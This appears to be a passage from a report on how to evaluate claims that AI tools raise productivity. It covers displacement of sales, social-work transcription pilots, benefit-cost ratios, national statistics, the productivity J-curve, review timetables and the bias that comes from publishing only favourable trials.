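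Suppose a shop's new AI assistant brings in £100,000 of extra sales a year with the same staff. Customers would otherwise have spent £70,000 of that at rival shops, £20,000 on other things in the same country, such as meals out, and £10,000 with sellers abroad. Value added is 40 per cent of sales everywhere, and the shop pays a foreign supplier £8,000 for the tool.

| Who is counting | Extra sales | Extra value added | After paying for the tool |
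|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | £100,000 | £40,000 | £32,000 |
| All shops of that kind | £30,000 | £12,000 | £4,000 |
| The country | £10,000 | £4,000 | −£4,000 |

Although the shop was right to buy the tool, a minister would be mistaken to add its £32,000 to a national total. These are only the immediate effects, however. If the rivals need fewer staff and those people find other work, the country gains whatever they produce in their new jobs.

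The randomised trial of the online retailer's chatbot is strong evidence about that retailer's sales, but it could not show how much of that money shoppers would otherwise have spent elsewhere. To find out, an evaluator could use bank card records to follow the same shoppers across many sellers, or check whether total sales in the trade grew faster in places where more shops had adopted AI.

### Transcription in social work

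Social workers spend only about 20 per cent of their week face to face with the people they help, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026). They spend much of the rest on records. Transcription tools record a conversation and draft the official note, and 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied the use of these tools in 17 authorities through 39 interviews, mostly with social workers.

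Reported savings vary widely. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* describes a pilot at the London council in which social workers said they spent 50 to 60 per cent less time on case notes and assessments. Morgan reported savings of up to nine hours a week. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, told the same webinar that some interviewees had halved their time producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Time spent checking drafts explains part of the difference. Some social workers read a draft through in two minutes, while others went through it line by line and saved no time.

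People who check drafts quickly may be passing errors on to others. Interviewees had caught invented text in their drafts, including a false report of suicidal thoughts. None thought they had missed such errors, but several had seen likely ones in colleagues' records. Bruff said nobody can yet tell how often errors get through, partly because councils under financial pressure evaluate efficiency more than the quality of records.

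A council could estimate the cost of errors by having someone compare a random sample of recordings with the final notes, and do the same for notes written without AI, which also contain mistakes. Suppose a social worker files 200 AI-drafted records a year, 5 per cent of the drafts contain a serious false statement, and she misses one in ten of those. One false record a year would reach the files. If correcting it takes £500 of staff time, that error costs more than a Copilot licence, before counting any harm to the family.

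How the council uses the remaining time matters as much. Suppose a team of ten social workers has 160 cases and the tool frees a tenth of their time after checking. The council can keep the caseload at 160 so that staff see families more often, raise it to 176, or cut one post and save about £50,000 a year. Only cutting the post appears directly in the accounts, and only raising the caseload increases a simple count of output. To value extra time with families, the council would need to record visits and, later, how many children are referred again.

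Morgan chose the first and said that his council never meant to save money, although some other areas had used the time to give social workers more cases. His staff had been working nine unpaid hours a week, about the most that the tool saved. If the tool only reduced unpaid overtime, output per paid hour would not change, even though staff would be much better off. The council measured how staff spent their time before the rollout and plans to do so again after a year, which should show where the saved hours went.

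Worcestershire County Council, which has a £98 million budget gap, is consulting on the third choice. Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reports that the council may cut the equivalent of 22 full-time social care posts while a transcription tool takes over administrative work. The council expects the tool to free 20 to 30 per cent of social workers' time. At that rate, 73 to 110 social workers would have to use it fully to make up for the 22 posts. If the tool freed only 10 per cent of their time, 220 would have to use it. Adam Kent, the council's deputy leader, denied that the purpose of AI was to get rid of staff and said it would change how services work, while the union Unison called the roles critical to safeguarding. Three days after that report, the Department of Health and Social Care published *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and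 free more time for care* (2026), whose title promises the first choice.

Larger caseloads could also lead more staff to resign. If recruiting a replacement and paying for agency cover costs £15,000, three extra resignations a year in the team of ten would cancel most of the £50,000. The tool could instead reduce resignations, since Morgan's staff reported less stress and he adopted it partly because he struggled to keep people. Resignation rates would show which happened, but a short pilot can't measure them.

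Probation officers in England and Wales have a similar tool, Justice Transcribe, which the government rolled out to all of them in February and March 2026. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, estimates that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year, worth £13.5 million at £30 an hour (Scottish Legal News, *England*). The office's *Productivity improvement* (2026) lists "realise and sustain benefits" as a separate step after rollout. For probation, that would mean counting how many of the saved hours officers spend supervising people.

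### The ratio and its range

Once the measurements are in, the evaluator can calculate a benefit-cost ratio like the one for a road:

ratio = (value of time saved × share that becomes useful output − harm from errors) ÷ full cost

Some evaluators would add the harm to the costs instead. With £300 of benefits, £100 of costs and £50 of harm, subtracting the harm from the benefits gives a ratio of 2.5, and adding it to the costs gives 2.0. The choice of method never changes whether the ratio is above 1, but anyone comparing two tools has to use the same method for both.

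The table applies the formula to an AI office assistant, per licence holder per year, at £30 an hour over 220 days. The 17 minutes come from the randomised trial of office workers, which measured only time spent on email. The top useful share, 40 per cent, is the highest consistent with the study of 718 software firms. The other shares, the harm and the costs beyond the licence are illustrative figures that a real evaluation would replace. The last column shows how much the ratio changes if one input changes and the others stay at their central values.

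| Input | Unfavourable | Central | Favourable | Ratio if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved a day | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| Share that becomes useful output | 10% | 25% | 40% | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| Full cost | £600 | £400 | £330 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Harm from errors | £50 | £25 | £0 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| **Ratio with all of them together** | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.5 | |

A range of 0.1 to 3.5 overstates the uncertainty, because all four inputs are unlikely to be at their worst or best at once. The evaluator can instead draw each input at random from its range, calculate the result, repeat this several thousand times, and report the range covering the middle 80 per cent of results. The draws should account for correlations between inputs, such as people saving more time because they check less.

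For an office assistant with a fixed price, the useful share and the minutes saved usually decide whether the ratio is above 1. Halving the licence fee would matter less than finding out what people did with the time they saved. Cost becomes decisive for agents that charge by use, and in social work the harm from errors could outweigh everything else. Displacement can also be decisive for a claim about the national economy. If only 30 per cent of the useful output were new to the country, the central ratio would fall from 1.1 to 0.3, while the employer's own ratio would stay at 1.1.

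## Looking for the gain in national statistics

The largest promises about AI concern the whole economy, and statistical offices already publish economy-wide output per hour every quarter. Anyone can use these figures without a firm's permission. But they measure only total productivity growth, while a forecast for AI is about how much of that growth AI causes.

### What growth accounting leaves over

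Economists split growth in labour productivity into two parts, using a method called *growth accounting*:

TFP growth = growth in output per hour − capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

Suppose output per hour rises by 2 per cent in a year, capital per hour rises by 3 per cent, and a third of national income goes to the owners of capital. The extra capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth, and TFP accounts for the other. Statisticians measure output, hours and capital, but they get TFP only by subtraction, so economists call it the *residual*.

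The split between equipment and TFP depends on capital's share of output. American workers received 52.9 per cent of non-farm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since 1947, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026) from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). If capital received all the rest, equipment would account for 1.4 points in the example and TFP for 0.6.

AI can affect both capital per hour and total factor productivity (TFP). A bank that buys servers to run AI adds to capital per hour. If its staff then produce more with the same equipment, the gain goes into TFP. TFP is a residual, so it also includes the effect of everything else not counted as labour or capital. The BLS lists influences on output per hour such as how fully firms use their capacity, how they organise production, the skill of their managers and the effort of their workers. These all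 end up in TFP, along with any mistake in measuring output, hours or equipment.

Such mistakes can be large. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) revised its estimates of hours worked in Britain, mainly because it had undercounted holidays. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the new estimates, together with small revisions to output, raise average growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent a year. If capital's share of income is a third, estimated TFP growth rises by about 0.4 percentage points a year.

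### The official forecasts

The British government must base its budgets on forecasts from the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). In October 2026 the OBR forecast that AI would add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, and called the scale and timing "highly uncertain". It expects underlying growth in output per hour to be 1.1 per cent in 2031, so AI would account for a little under a fifth of it. Official statistics in 2031 will not show AI's contribution separately, so a checker will have to estimate what growth would have been without it.

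The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) describes its method and includes alternative scenarios. With its November 2025 forecast, the OBR also estimated that if productivity growth were 0.5 points a year higher than expected, for any reason, the government would borrow about £50 billion less by 2030–31. If growth were 0.5 points lower, it would borrow about £40 billion more. In proportion, losing the 0.2 points from AI would increase borrowing by up to £16 billion, about as much as the £15 billion margin by which the OBR expects the government to meet its main budget target in 2029–30.

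The other forecasts described earlier go higher. The OECD economists' range for Britain is 0.4 to 1.3 points a year, and the range cited by Bellon and colleagues is roughly 0.15 to 0.75 points of labour productivity.

The OBR has often been too optimistic about productivity growth. By March 2025 it had cut its medium-term assumption over ten years from around 2.2 per cent to 1¼ per cent, because growth kept falling short (OBR, 2025). The new estimates of hours make some of its old forecasts look less wrong. A checker should therefore decide in advance whether to judge a forecast against the first published figures or the revised ones, since the choice could change the result.

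### How hard 0.2 points is to see

The sample-size formula for trials also works here, with years in place of workers:

years needed before and after = 15.7 × (standard deviation of annual growth ÷ extra growth)²

The five most recent British figures for year-on-year growth range from 1.5 to 4.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, which the table rounds to 1.

| Forecast | Extra growth a year | Years of data needed on each side |
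|---|---|---|
| OBR | 0.2 points | 390 |
| OECD economists, slow adoption | 0.4 points | 100 |
| OECD economists, fast adoption | 1.3 points | 9 |

These numbers are rough because the formula treats each year as independent. Good years often follow bad ones, so long averages are steadier than the formula implies. Economists can also allow for known shocks such as energy prices. Even if that halved the standard deviation, testing the OBR's forecast would still take about 100 years of data on each side. National data could refute the most ambitious forecast within a decade, but they can't test the OBR's soon enough to be useful.

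Revisions also make gains from AI harder to find. In August 2026 the ONS reported, using its old method, that output per hour had fallen by 0.2 per cent in the year to the second quarter. In November the ONS (2026) made the new method its headline measure and revised growth over the same period to 1.7 per cent. By the third quarter, output per hour was 8.8 per cent above its 2019 level on the new method and 3.4 per cent above it on the old one. The gap averages about 0.7 percentage points a year, more than three times the OBR's estimate of AI's effect. In *Q3 2026*, McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles warn that anyone who takes one figure from each series can mistake a change of method for a change in productivity. One weakness of the new method is that it assumes workers take all the holiday they are entitled to.

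American revisions are smaller but still matter. The BLS first put annualised productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8 per cent. Quartz reported in June that the BLS had cut this to 0.3 per cent, and in August the BLS put it back to 0.8. In March, according to the BLS, lower estimates of hours worked and one more quarter of data raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. That increase of 0.2 percentage points is as large as the whole effect the OBR attributes to AI.

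Housing also distorts the British figures. Statisticians count the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes as output, although almost nobody works to produce it. Aubrey (2026), in *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?*, calculates that this added a total of 0.5 points to productivity growth between 2019 and the end of 2025, or less than 0.1 points a year, largely because housing costs rose. An AI effect of 0.2 points a year would have added 1.2 points over the same six years. However, few firms used AI for most of that period, so its real effect was probably smaller and harder to tell apart from rent. The BLS leaves owner-occupied housing out of its business measure, so anyone comparing the two countries should leave it out of the British figures too.

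### Who credits AI for the recent growth

American productivity has grown fast enough to make AI a tempting explanation. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the latest quarterly figure, released on 5 November. The 3.6 per cent is an annualised rate, which is how much output per hour would rise if it grew at the same pace for four quarters. It rose by about 0.9 per cent in the quarter itself. The BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports slower growth over the whole year, at 2.1 per cent.

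Output per hour has risen by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The 0.6-point improvement is large compared with most forecasts for AI. But 2.1 per cent is the average since 1947, and almost three of the years since 2019 came before ChatGPT's release. Productivity growth has therefore returned to its long-run average, which it had often reached before generative AI.

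Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) links the 4.9 per cent annualised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy investment in AI. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that a lack of hiring may be holding productivity back. According to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argues that the American rise comes largely from technology firms whose payrolls have stopped growing or shrunk. He dates the change to 2022, when interest rates were rising and AI agents did not yet exist.

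In Britain, output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as output grew by 2.0 per cent and hours fell by 0.5 per cent. Before these figures came out, the economist John Van Reenen wrote that Britain might be seeing the "first macro-economic flowers of the AI boom", as Aubrey recounts. Afterwards, the Financial Times suggested that AI might explain part of the strong quarter. The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator*, written about earlier British data, argues that productivity has not really improved if it rises only because hours stop growing while output grows more slowly than it used to. That is a good reason to look at output and hours separately, but if AI let firms produce the same output with fewer people, productivity would have improved, and national output per hour would rise in the same way.

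Companies attribute more to AI than the data clearly support. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, even though its effects are not clear in aggregate data. Layoffs show a similar gap. American employers cited AI in 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Human Resources Director*. Yet Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated that employment in the industries most exposed to AI was only about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months. The two figures measure different things, since people who lose one job may find another in the same industry. Companies may also blame AI for job cuts to avoid giving a less flattering explanation, such as weak sales.

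### Building data centres and using AI

Spending on AI can raise national output even if nobody gains from using it. Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Statisticians add the $10 billion to investment and subtract the $6 billion of imports, so GDP is $4 billion higher that year. Builders and electricians earned that money before the data centre had any customers. If they would otherwise have built offices, the data centre adds less than $4 billion to GDP.

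Once the data centre opens, its sales count as output of the information sector. It needs few staff, so output per worker in that sector rises. Suppose a bank pays it $1 billion for AI services and gets nothing useful. The information sector's value added rises by up to $1 billion, while the bank's falls by $1 billion because it has spent more to produce the same output. The two changes roughly cancel in the national total, but the information sector's figures alone would suggest a boom.

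The largest American gains are in that sector. The St. Louis Fed calculated that the sector's productivity grew by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 per cent for the whole economy. The sector includes software firms, which use AI heavily, as well as companies that sell it, so the figure mixes gains from using AI with gains from supplying it.

The British information sector mixes them too. Aubrey finds that its two fastest-growing parts are information services, which includes data centres, and telecommunications. Some of the growth in telecommunications comes from a price index that the ONS introduced in 2022. The index has fallen by 21 per cent since 2019, and when measured prices fall, the same sales count as more output.

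The OBR expects productivity growth to speed up first in the sectors that produce AI and later in those that adopt it. Bellon and colleagues expect most of the eventual gain to come from adopters, as it did with earlier information technology. Anyone checking for the gains should therefore look in adopting industries such as insurance and law, and report the information sector separately.

### Comparing industries

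National figures can't show what would have happened without AI, but industries that use little of it offer a rough comparison. Eric Basmajian, who runs the research firm EPB Research, grouped the three American industries that use AI most: information, professional services and finance. Their output per worker has grown by about 5 per cent a year since the end of 2022, up from a trend of 2.2 per cent between 2005 and 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. Difference-in-differences gives

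(5 − 2.2) − (1.4 − 0.9) = 2.3 points a year.

The three industries produce about a quarter of private output, so if AI caused the whole difference, it would be adding about 0.6 points a year to private-sector productivity. That is three times the OBR's forecast for Britain and within the OECD economists' range.

The information sector shows why AI may not have caused all of the productivity gain. Between the end of 2022 and the middle of 2026, the sector's output rose by 35 per cent and its payroll fell by 10 per cent, so output per job rose by 50 per cent. Human Resources Director calculates that output per job is 19 per cent above its earlier trend. But companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and some of the job losses may have reversed that hiring. If all the lost jobs were already surplus at the end of 2022, and output per job was then on trend, removing this effect would cut the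 19 per cent to about 7. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much of the gain could have a cause other than AI.

The sector's trend growth was also already high, at nearly 7 per cent a year on the same figures. The two groups of industries were growing at different rates long before generative AI, and the comparison is fair only if those rates would have continued without it.

In a note of 26 October 2026, Goldman Sachs's economists found that American industries outside manufacturing that rely more on AI had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment, and both links were statistically significant. This could be because AI lets firms manage with fewer people, or because AI-heavy industries hired too many people in 2021 or suffered more when interest rates rose. The result is about employment, so it can't show whether the remaining workers produce more.

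The picture is less encouraging for British industries. The table shows annual percentage growth in output per worker for six of the sectors in the OBR's published figures.

| Sector | 2016 to 2019 | 2022 to Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 to Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 5.6 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5 | −3.9 | 0.3 |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 1.1 | −0.8 | 3.7 |
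| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1 | −3.3 | 3.2 |
| Wholesale and retail | 1.2 | −2.0 | 2.4 |
| Transport and storage | −1.2 | 7.8 | 2.7 |

The first three match Basmajian's AI-heavy group. The OBR names hotels and restaurants, and wholesale and retail, as sectors that AI probably affects less. On simple averages, growth in the latest period was 0.8 points faster than before the pandemic in the AI-heavy group, and 1.7 points faster in hotels and shops. Compared with 2022 to 2024, growth was 5.0 points faster in the AI-heavy group and 5.5 points faster in hotels and shops. Neither comparison suggests that AI-heavy sectors have pulled ahead.

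Adding transport to the comparison group changes the result. The AI-heavy sectors then do 1.6 points worse than the others against the pre-pandemic baseline, but 3.1 points better against the later one. Promoters and critics could each pick the result they prefer, so a checker should choose the industries and baseline years before seeing the data. The ONS plans to publish industry figures based on its new method in March 2027, so a checker still has time to do this.

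### Comparing firms

Data on individual firms are more promising, because there are thousands of firms and they adopt AI at different times. National data would have to cover 390 years after the arrival of AI. The OBR puts the share of British businesses using AI at 30 per cent in September 2026, close to the other counts described earlier. If those firms are of average size and produce the whole 0.2 points of extra national growth, each gains about 0.67 points a year (0.2 ÷ 0.30), or 2 per cent after three years. If three-year growth in output per worker varies between firms with a standard deviation of 30 points, then by the same formula, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 3,500 firms that use AI and 3,500 that don't. A statistical office could reach those numbers by linking its AI survey to tax and payroll records.

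Even with a large sample, comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can mislead. As in the smaller studies, early adopters may already have been growing faster, and they may take sales from rivals. Both would make AI's national effect look larger than it is. The comparison can also understate the effect. If an accountancy firm uses AI and cuts its fees, its customers benefit even if they don't use AI, and a comparison between firms would miss that part of the gain. Comparing whole industries would capture more of the effects on rivals and customers, so a checker should make both comparisons. A large gap between the results would suggest that gains and losses at some firms are affecting others.

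Checks that use total factor productivity have to wait for the data, which must cover equipment as well as staff and sales. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* for 2025 only in November 2026. Industry results for 2026, the first full year in which many firms had AI agents, may not arrive until late 2027.

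## Deciding when the verdict is due

A promoter whose forecast has missed can always say that the check came too early. This is often reasonable, because some of the most important technologies took decades to raise output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why. Firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a major new technology, and statisticians count the hours spent reorganising but not the value of what those hours create.

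### Why measured productivity can dip first

Suppose a firm has ten staff, each of whom brings in £100,000 of sales a year. It buys AI software, and in the first year two of them stop serving customers to rewrite procedures, tidy the firm's records and train colleagues. One person continues this work in the second year. Assume that each year one person spends on this work adds £20,000 to the firm's sales in every later year.

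| Year | Staff reorganising | Sales | Value of the reorganisation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | £1,000,000 | 0 | £1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | £800,000 | £200,000 | £1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | £940,000 | £100,000 | £1,040,000 |
| 3 onwards | 0 | £1,060,000 | 0 | £1,060,000 |

The firm pays ten people throughout, so its measured output per worker falls by 20 per cent, recovers to 6 per cent below the starting point, and then settles 6 per cent above it, forming a J shape on a graph. If accountants valued the new procedures as they would value a machine, they would see no fall.

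From the third year, the error reverses. Statisticians count the extra £60,000 of sales but not the £300,000 asset that produces it, so they record higher TFP when the firm is only earning a return on its investment. It takes until the seventh year for the firm's total sales since the purchase to catch up with what they would have been without the software.

For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula that amounts to this:

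understatement of TFP growth = uncounted investment per £1 counted × counted investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the existing stock)

Software might be 2 per cent of output, with £9 of uncounted investment for every £1 spent on it. If software investment then grows by 8 per cent a year while the stock of software grows by 5 per cent, official figures understate TFP growth by 0.54 percentage points (9 × 0.02 × 3). If investment growth slows to 5 per cent, the error disappears. If it slows to 3 per cent, official figures overstate TFP growth by 0.36 points. The dip therefore appears only while investment is growing faster than the stock, however large that investment is. Companies' research spending also creates large hidden assets, but it has grown so steadily that correcting for them hardly changes the productivity figures.

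### How long earlier technologies took

When factories first switched to electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The big gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing the economic historian Paul David, say this took a generation. The gains from computers were also slow to appear. In 1987, about two decades into the computer age, the economist Robert Solow complained that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

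In the journal version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure, after allowing for hidden assets linked to computer hardware and software. Because they could not observe those assets directly, they relied on an earlier finding that investors valued each $1 of a company's computer capital at about $12 (standard error $4), and treated most of the difference as the value of training and reorganisation. The method assumes that share prices are right, so during an AI boom it would treat investors' hopes as evidence of hidden assets.

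The estimates also show that a promoter could keep asking for patience for well over a decade. In the 2018 version, hardware had reached the upward part of the J by 2016, but software was still in a dip that had begun in the 1990s. Correcting for hidden assets raised the level of American productivity throughout, but it did not explain the slowdown and in fact made it larger. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 per cent in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 points. With hidden assets included, it fell from 2.53 to 0.85 per cent, a drop of 1.68 points.

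BCG's forecast already includes this defence. BCG warns in its method note that, because of the J-curve, gains may arrive later than its adoption curve implies, but does not say how much later.

Generative AI may raise productivity sooner than electricity did, but its fast adoption is only weak evidence of that. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet. But a worker can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a firm may need years to redesign jobs.

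### When the tool has already changed

Promoters can also reply, often correctly, that the check tested software nobody would buy today. METR measures AI models by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

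At that pace, a single study three years after deployment would cover ten doublings of the time horizon, or a thousandfold increase. Even quick research soon becomes outdated. The time horizon probably more than doubled in the four months between the last of Chen and Stratton's data on software firms and the August version of their paper.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

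AI is also getting cheaper, but estimates of how fast vary widely because they measure different things. Suppliers charge by the *token*, a short piece of text.

| What the researchers measured | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given test score | 92% (13-fold) |
| Price per token for a given capability, weighted by use | 71% |
| Posted price per token for a given capability | 40% |
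| Average price that customers paid per token | 17% |

The top figure comes from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI. As an example of falling prices, Roodman and Bye report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a science exam fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The 71 and 17 per cent figures are from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), and the 40 per cent figure is from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all, but the data covered few of the cheapest models and could not be used to test Epoch AI's estimate.

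Both price studies found that the fall in prices comes almost entirely from new models, while the posted prices of existing ones barely change. A department that stays on an old version will miss most of the saving, and one that pays a fixed licence fee will save nothing until the supplier lowers the fee.

Better test scores do not always mean more useful work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models, including the two that led its capability index, on its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees. An old trial is therefore a poorer guide to coding, where software can check the answer, than to work that depends on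 judgement.

Chen and Stratton provide a direct test of the argument because they applied the same method to assistants and to the agents that followed. The agents improved the step they were meant to improve, but review still delayed the rest of the process. A future tool that also speeds up review could change that result.

Promoters who dismiss a disappointing 2024 trial as out of date cannot consistently keep quoting gains from trials in 2022 and 2023. Some of the figures in BCG's model came from those earlier trials.

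### Telling a late gain from no gain

Either reply could be true of a particular tool, but people could also use either one to excuse any result forever. Evaluators can test each reply by checking other things that should be true if it is right.

A J-curve depends on reorganisation, so an evaluator should record how many hours staff spent on it. The ratio of $12 of market value to $1 of computer capital gives a rough idea of the scale. If each £1 of software came with about £9 of other investment, a Copilot licence at £277 a year would need roughly £2,500 of training and redesign. A department that gave each user four hours of training, worth £120, has barely begun that investment and can't blame a dip in productivity on it. The department could argue that a bigger effort would bring a gain, but it would then have to add the £2,500 to the costs and recalculate the benefit-cost ratio.

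Comparing results by date of adoption helps to separate the explanations. The table shows what an evaluator would expect to find in firms that adopted AI in different years if each explanation alone were true and the eventual gain were 6 per cent.

| Explanation | 2024 adopters, measured in 2026 | 2024 adopters, measured in 2028 | 2026 adopters, measured in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains take about four years | 0 | 6% | 0 |
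| The tools improved after 2026 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| There is no gain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Measuring only the 2024 adopters would not distinguish a slow gain from a better tool. Comparing them with newer adopters does, but early adopters may be better managed, which would make experience look more valuable than it is. A survey of current users also makes the older group look better, because it leaves out firms that gave up on the tool or went out of business. The sample should therefore include every firm that started using the tool, and evaluators should compare each firm's output with its own record before adoption. Newer adopters may also learn from earlier ones and reorganise faster, so a real delay could be shorter for them.

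If the gains come from reorganisation, firms that spent more on it should show a larger initial fall in productivity and then a larger gain. If firms that spent a lot still show no gain after several years, that would be strong evidence against a promoter's claim that the gains are only delayed.

### A timetable to agree before the start

Evaluators can't wait for AI to stop changing, and they shouldn't judge it in its first weeks. They can agree a series of review dates with the promoter before anyone sees a result. The schedule below suits an office tool in a large organisation, and the exact months are a suggestion.

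| Time | What to record | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rollout | Baseline, forecast, planned hours of reorganisation | Whether anyone can test the forecast |
| 3 months | Share of staff using the tool each week, and blind marks for a sample of work | Whether to change the training or stop |
| 12 months | Finished work per paid hour, compared with teams that don't have the tool | A first estimate of the gain |
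| 30 months | The same measures, split by date of adoption | Whether the gain has grown |
| 36 months | Publication of all the results | After this date, "too early" no longer counts |

At each stage, evaluators should also record which model version staff were using, which features the licence included and when the supplier last changed either.

National Highways uses a three-year interval, which would have been fair to the firm in the example, whose sales passed their old level in the third year. A promoter who expects a longer dip should state at the outset the year in which measured output will pass the baseline, and include the cost of waiting in the business case. The deadline can then be moved to a year after that date, but only if the change is made before the rollout.

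If two studies of output each have a 5 per cent risk of showing a gain that isn't there, a promoter has a nearly 10 per cent chance of getting at least one falsely favourable result. Evaluators can bring that back to about 5 per cent by halving the risk allowed in each study, which takes about a fifth more people.

By the thirtieth month there may be few teams without AI left to compare against, unless the organisation staggers the rollout over two years or finds a similar organisation that is waiting to adopt AI.

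If the supplier releases a much better model between the studies, a short trial can show whether the earlier result still holds. Evaluators would randomly assign tasks to the old and new versions for a few weeks, as long as the supplier still offers both. If the new version saves little more time than the old one, the earlier result stands. If it saves much more, the promoter can make a new forecast with its own deadline, while the old version's result stays on the record.

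### What falls due, and when

Several forecasts already have dates, though few of the promoters who made them have said how anyone should check them.

| Claim | Due | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in four countries: AI raises productivity by 1.4% over three years | About January 2029 | Firms' accounts, not another survey of opinions |
| BCG: 22% of firms process data with machine learning | 2029 | The same question in the official survey |
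| Clifford, citing Google's report: £400 billion added to the economy | 2030 | National output per hour, and firms with and without AI |
| British government: £55 billion to £140 billion | 2030 | Firms with and without AI |
| Public First for Google Cloud: public sector saves £38 billion a year | 2030 | Departments' spending, and the services they deliver |
| OBR: 0.2 points a year on productivity growth | 2031 | Firms with and without AI |
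| OECD economists: 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 2034 | National figures for the top of the range, firms' records for the rest |
| Public First for Microsoft: £550 billion gain to the economy | 2035 | National output per hour, and firms with and without AI |
| BCG: £1 trillion of extra output in total | 2036 | Adoption, and gains at the firms that adopted |
| British government: £45 billion a year from digital public services | No date | Nothing, until ministers set one |

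The £400 billion figure will be the easiest of the national claims to judge. Public First equated it with 2.6 per cent a year, and by the formula used earlier for national statistics, detecting an effect that large would take only two or three years of data on each side of AI's arrival. If growth has not risen by close to that much when the figures for 2030 come out, the shortfall cannot be blamed on checking too early. The government's central estimate of £120 billion is less than a third as large, so it could still be right even if the £400 billion is refuted.

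## Who should check, and with whose data

Nobody is responsible for checking most of the forecasts that fall due between 2029 and 2036, and AI companies influence much of the research that could test them. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies on productivity claims about AI in British public services. Parker, an associate director there, writes that the industry shapes much of what researchers study and how they frame the results, so companies are too often "mark(et)ing their own homework". The institute also found that the range of estimates rarely appears beside the headline figure, that positive findings get more attention than neutral ones, and that researchers rarely return to a pilot to see whether its gains lasted.

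*Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) quotes the briefing's warning that a single estimate can help to "lock in technology choices for years to come". According to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings*, the institute also objects to studies that use language models to judge which tasks language models can do. The £6.3 billion estimate for the civil service, described earlier, relies on that method.

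Parker says the institute did not mean to single out particular studies, and industry money does not make a result wrong. Microsoft helped to run one of the better trials of coding assistants. Microsoft's think tank, the AI Economy Institute, has also appointed academic fellows, including two economists from the University of Essex (*Essex Economists appointed fellows at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute*, 2026). Microsoft lists another fellow, Ilan Strauss, with a theme that begins "Unfulfilled Promises?".

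Selective publication can do more damage than a badly run trial. Suppose a tool raises output by 3 per cent, and its supplier runs 20 small trials, each with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The supplier publishes only the trials that show a gain distinguishable from zero, which means a gain of at least 7.8 per cent (1.96 × 4). About two of the 20 will pass by luck. Even if every trial is sound, the published ones will show an average gain of almost 10 per cent, about three times the true gain.

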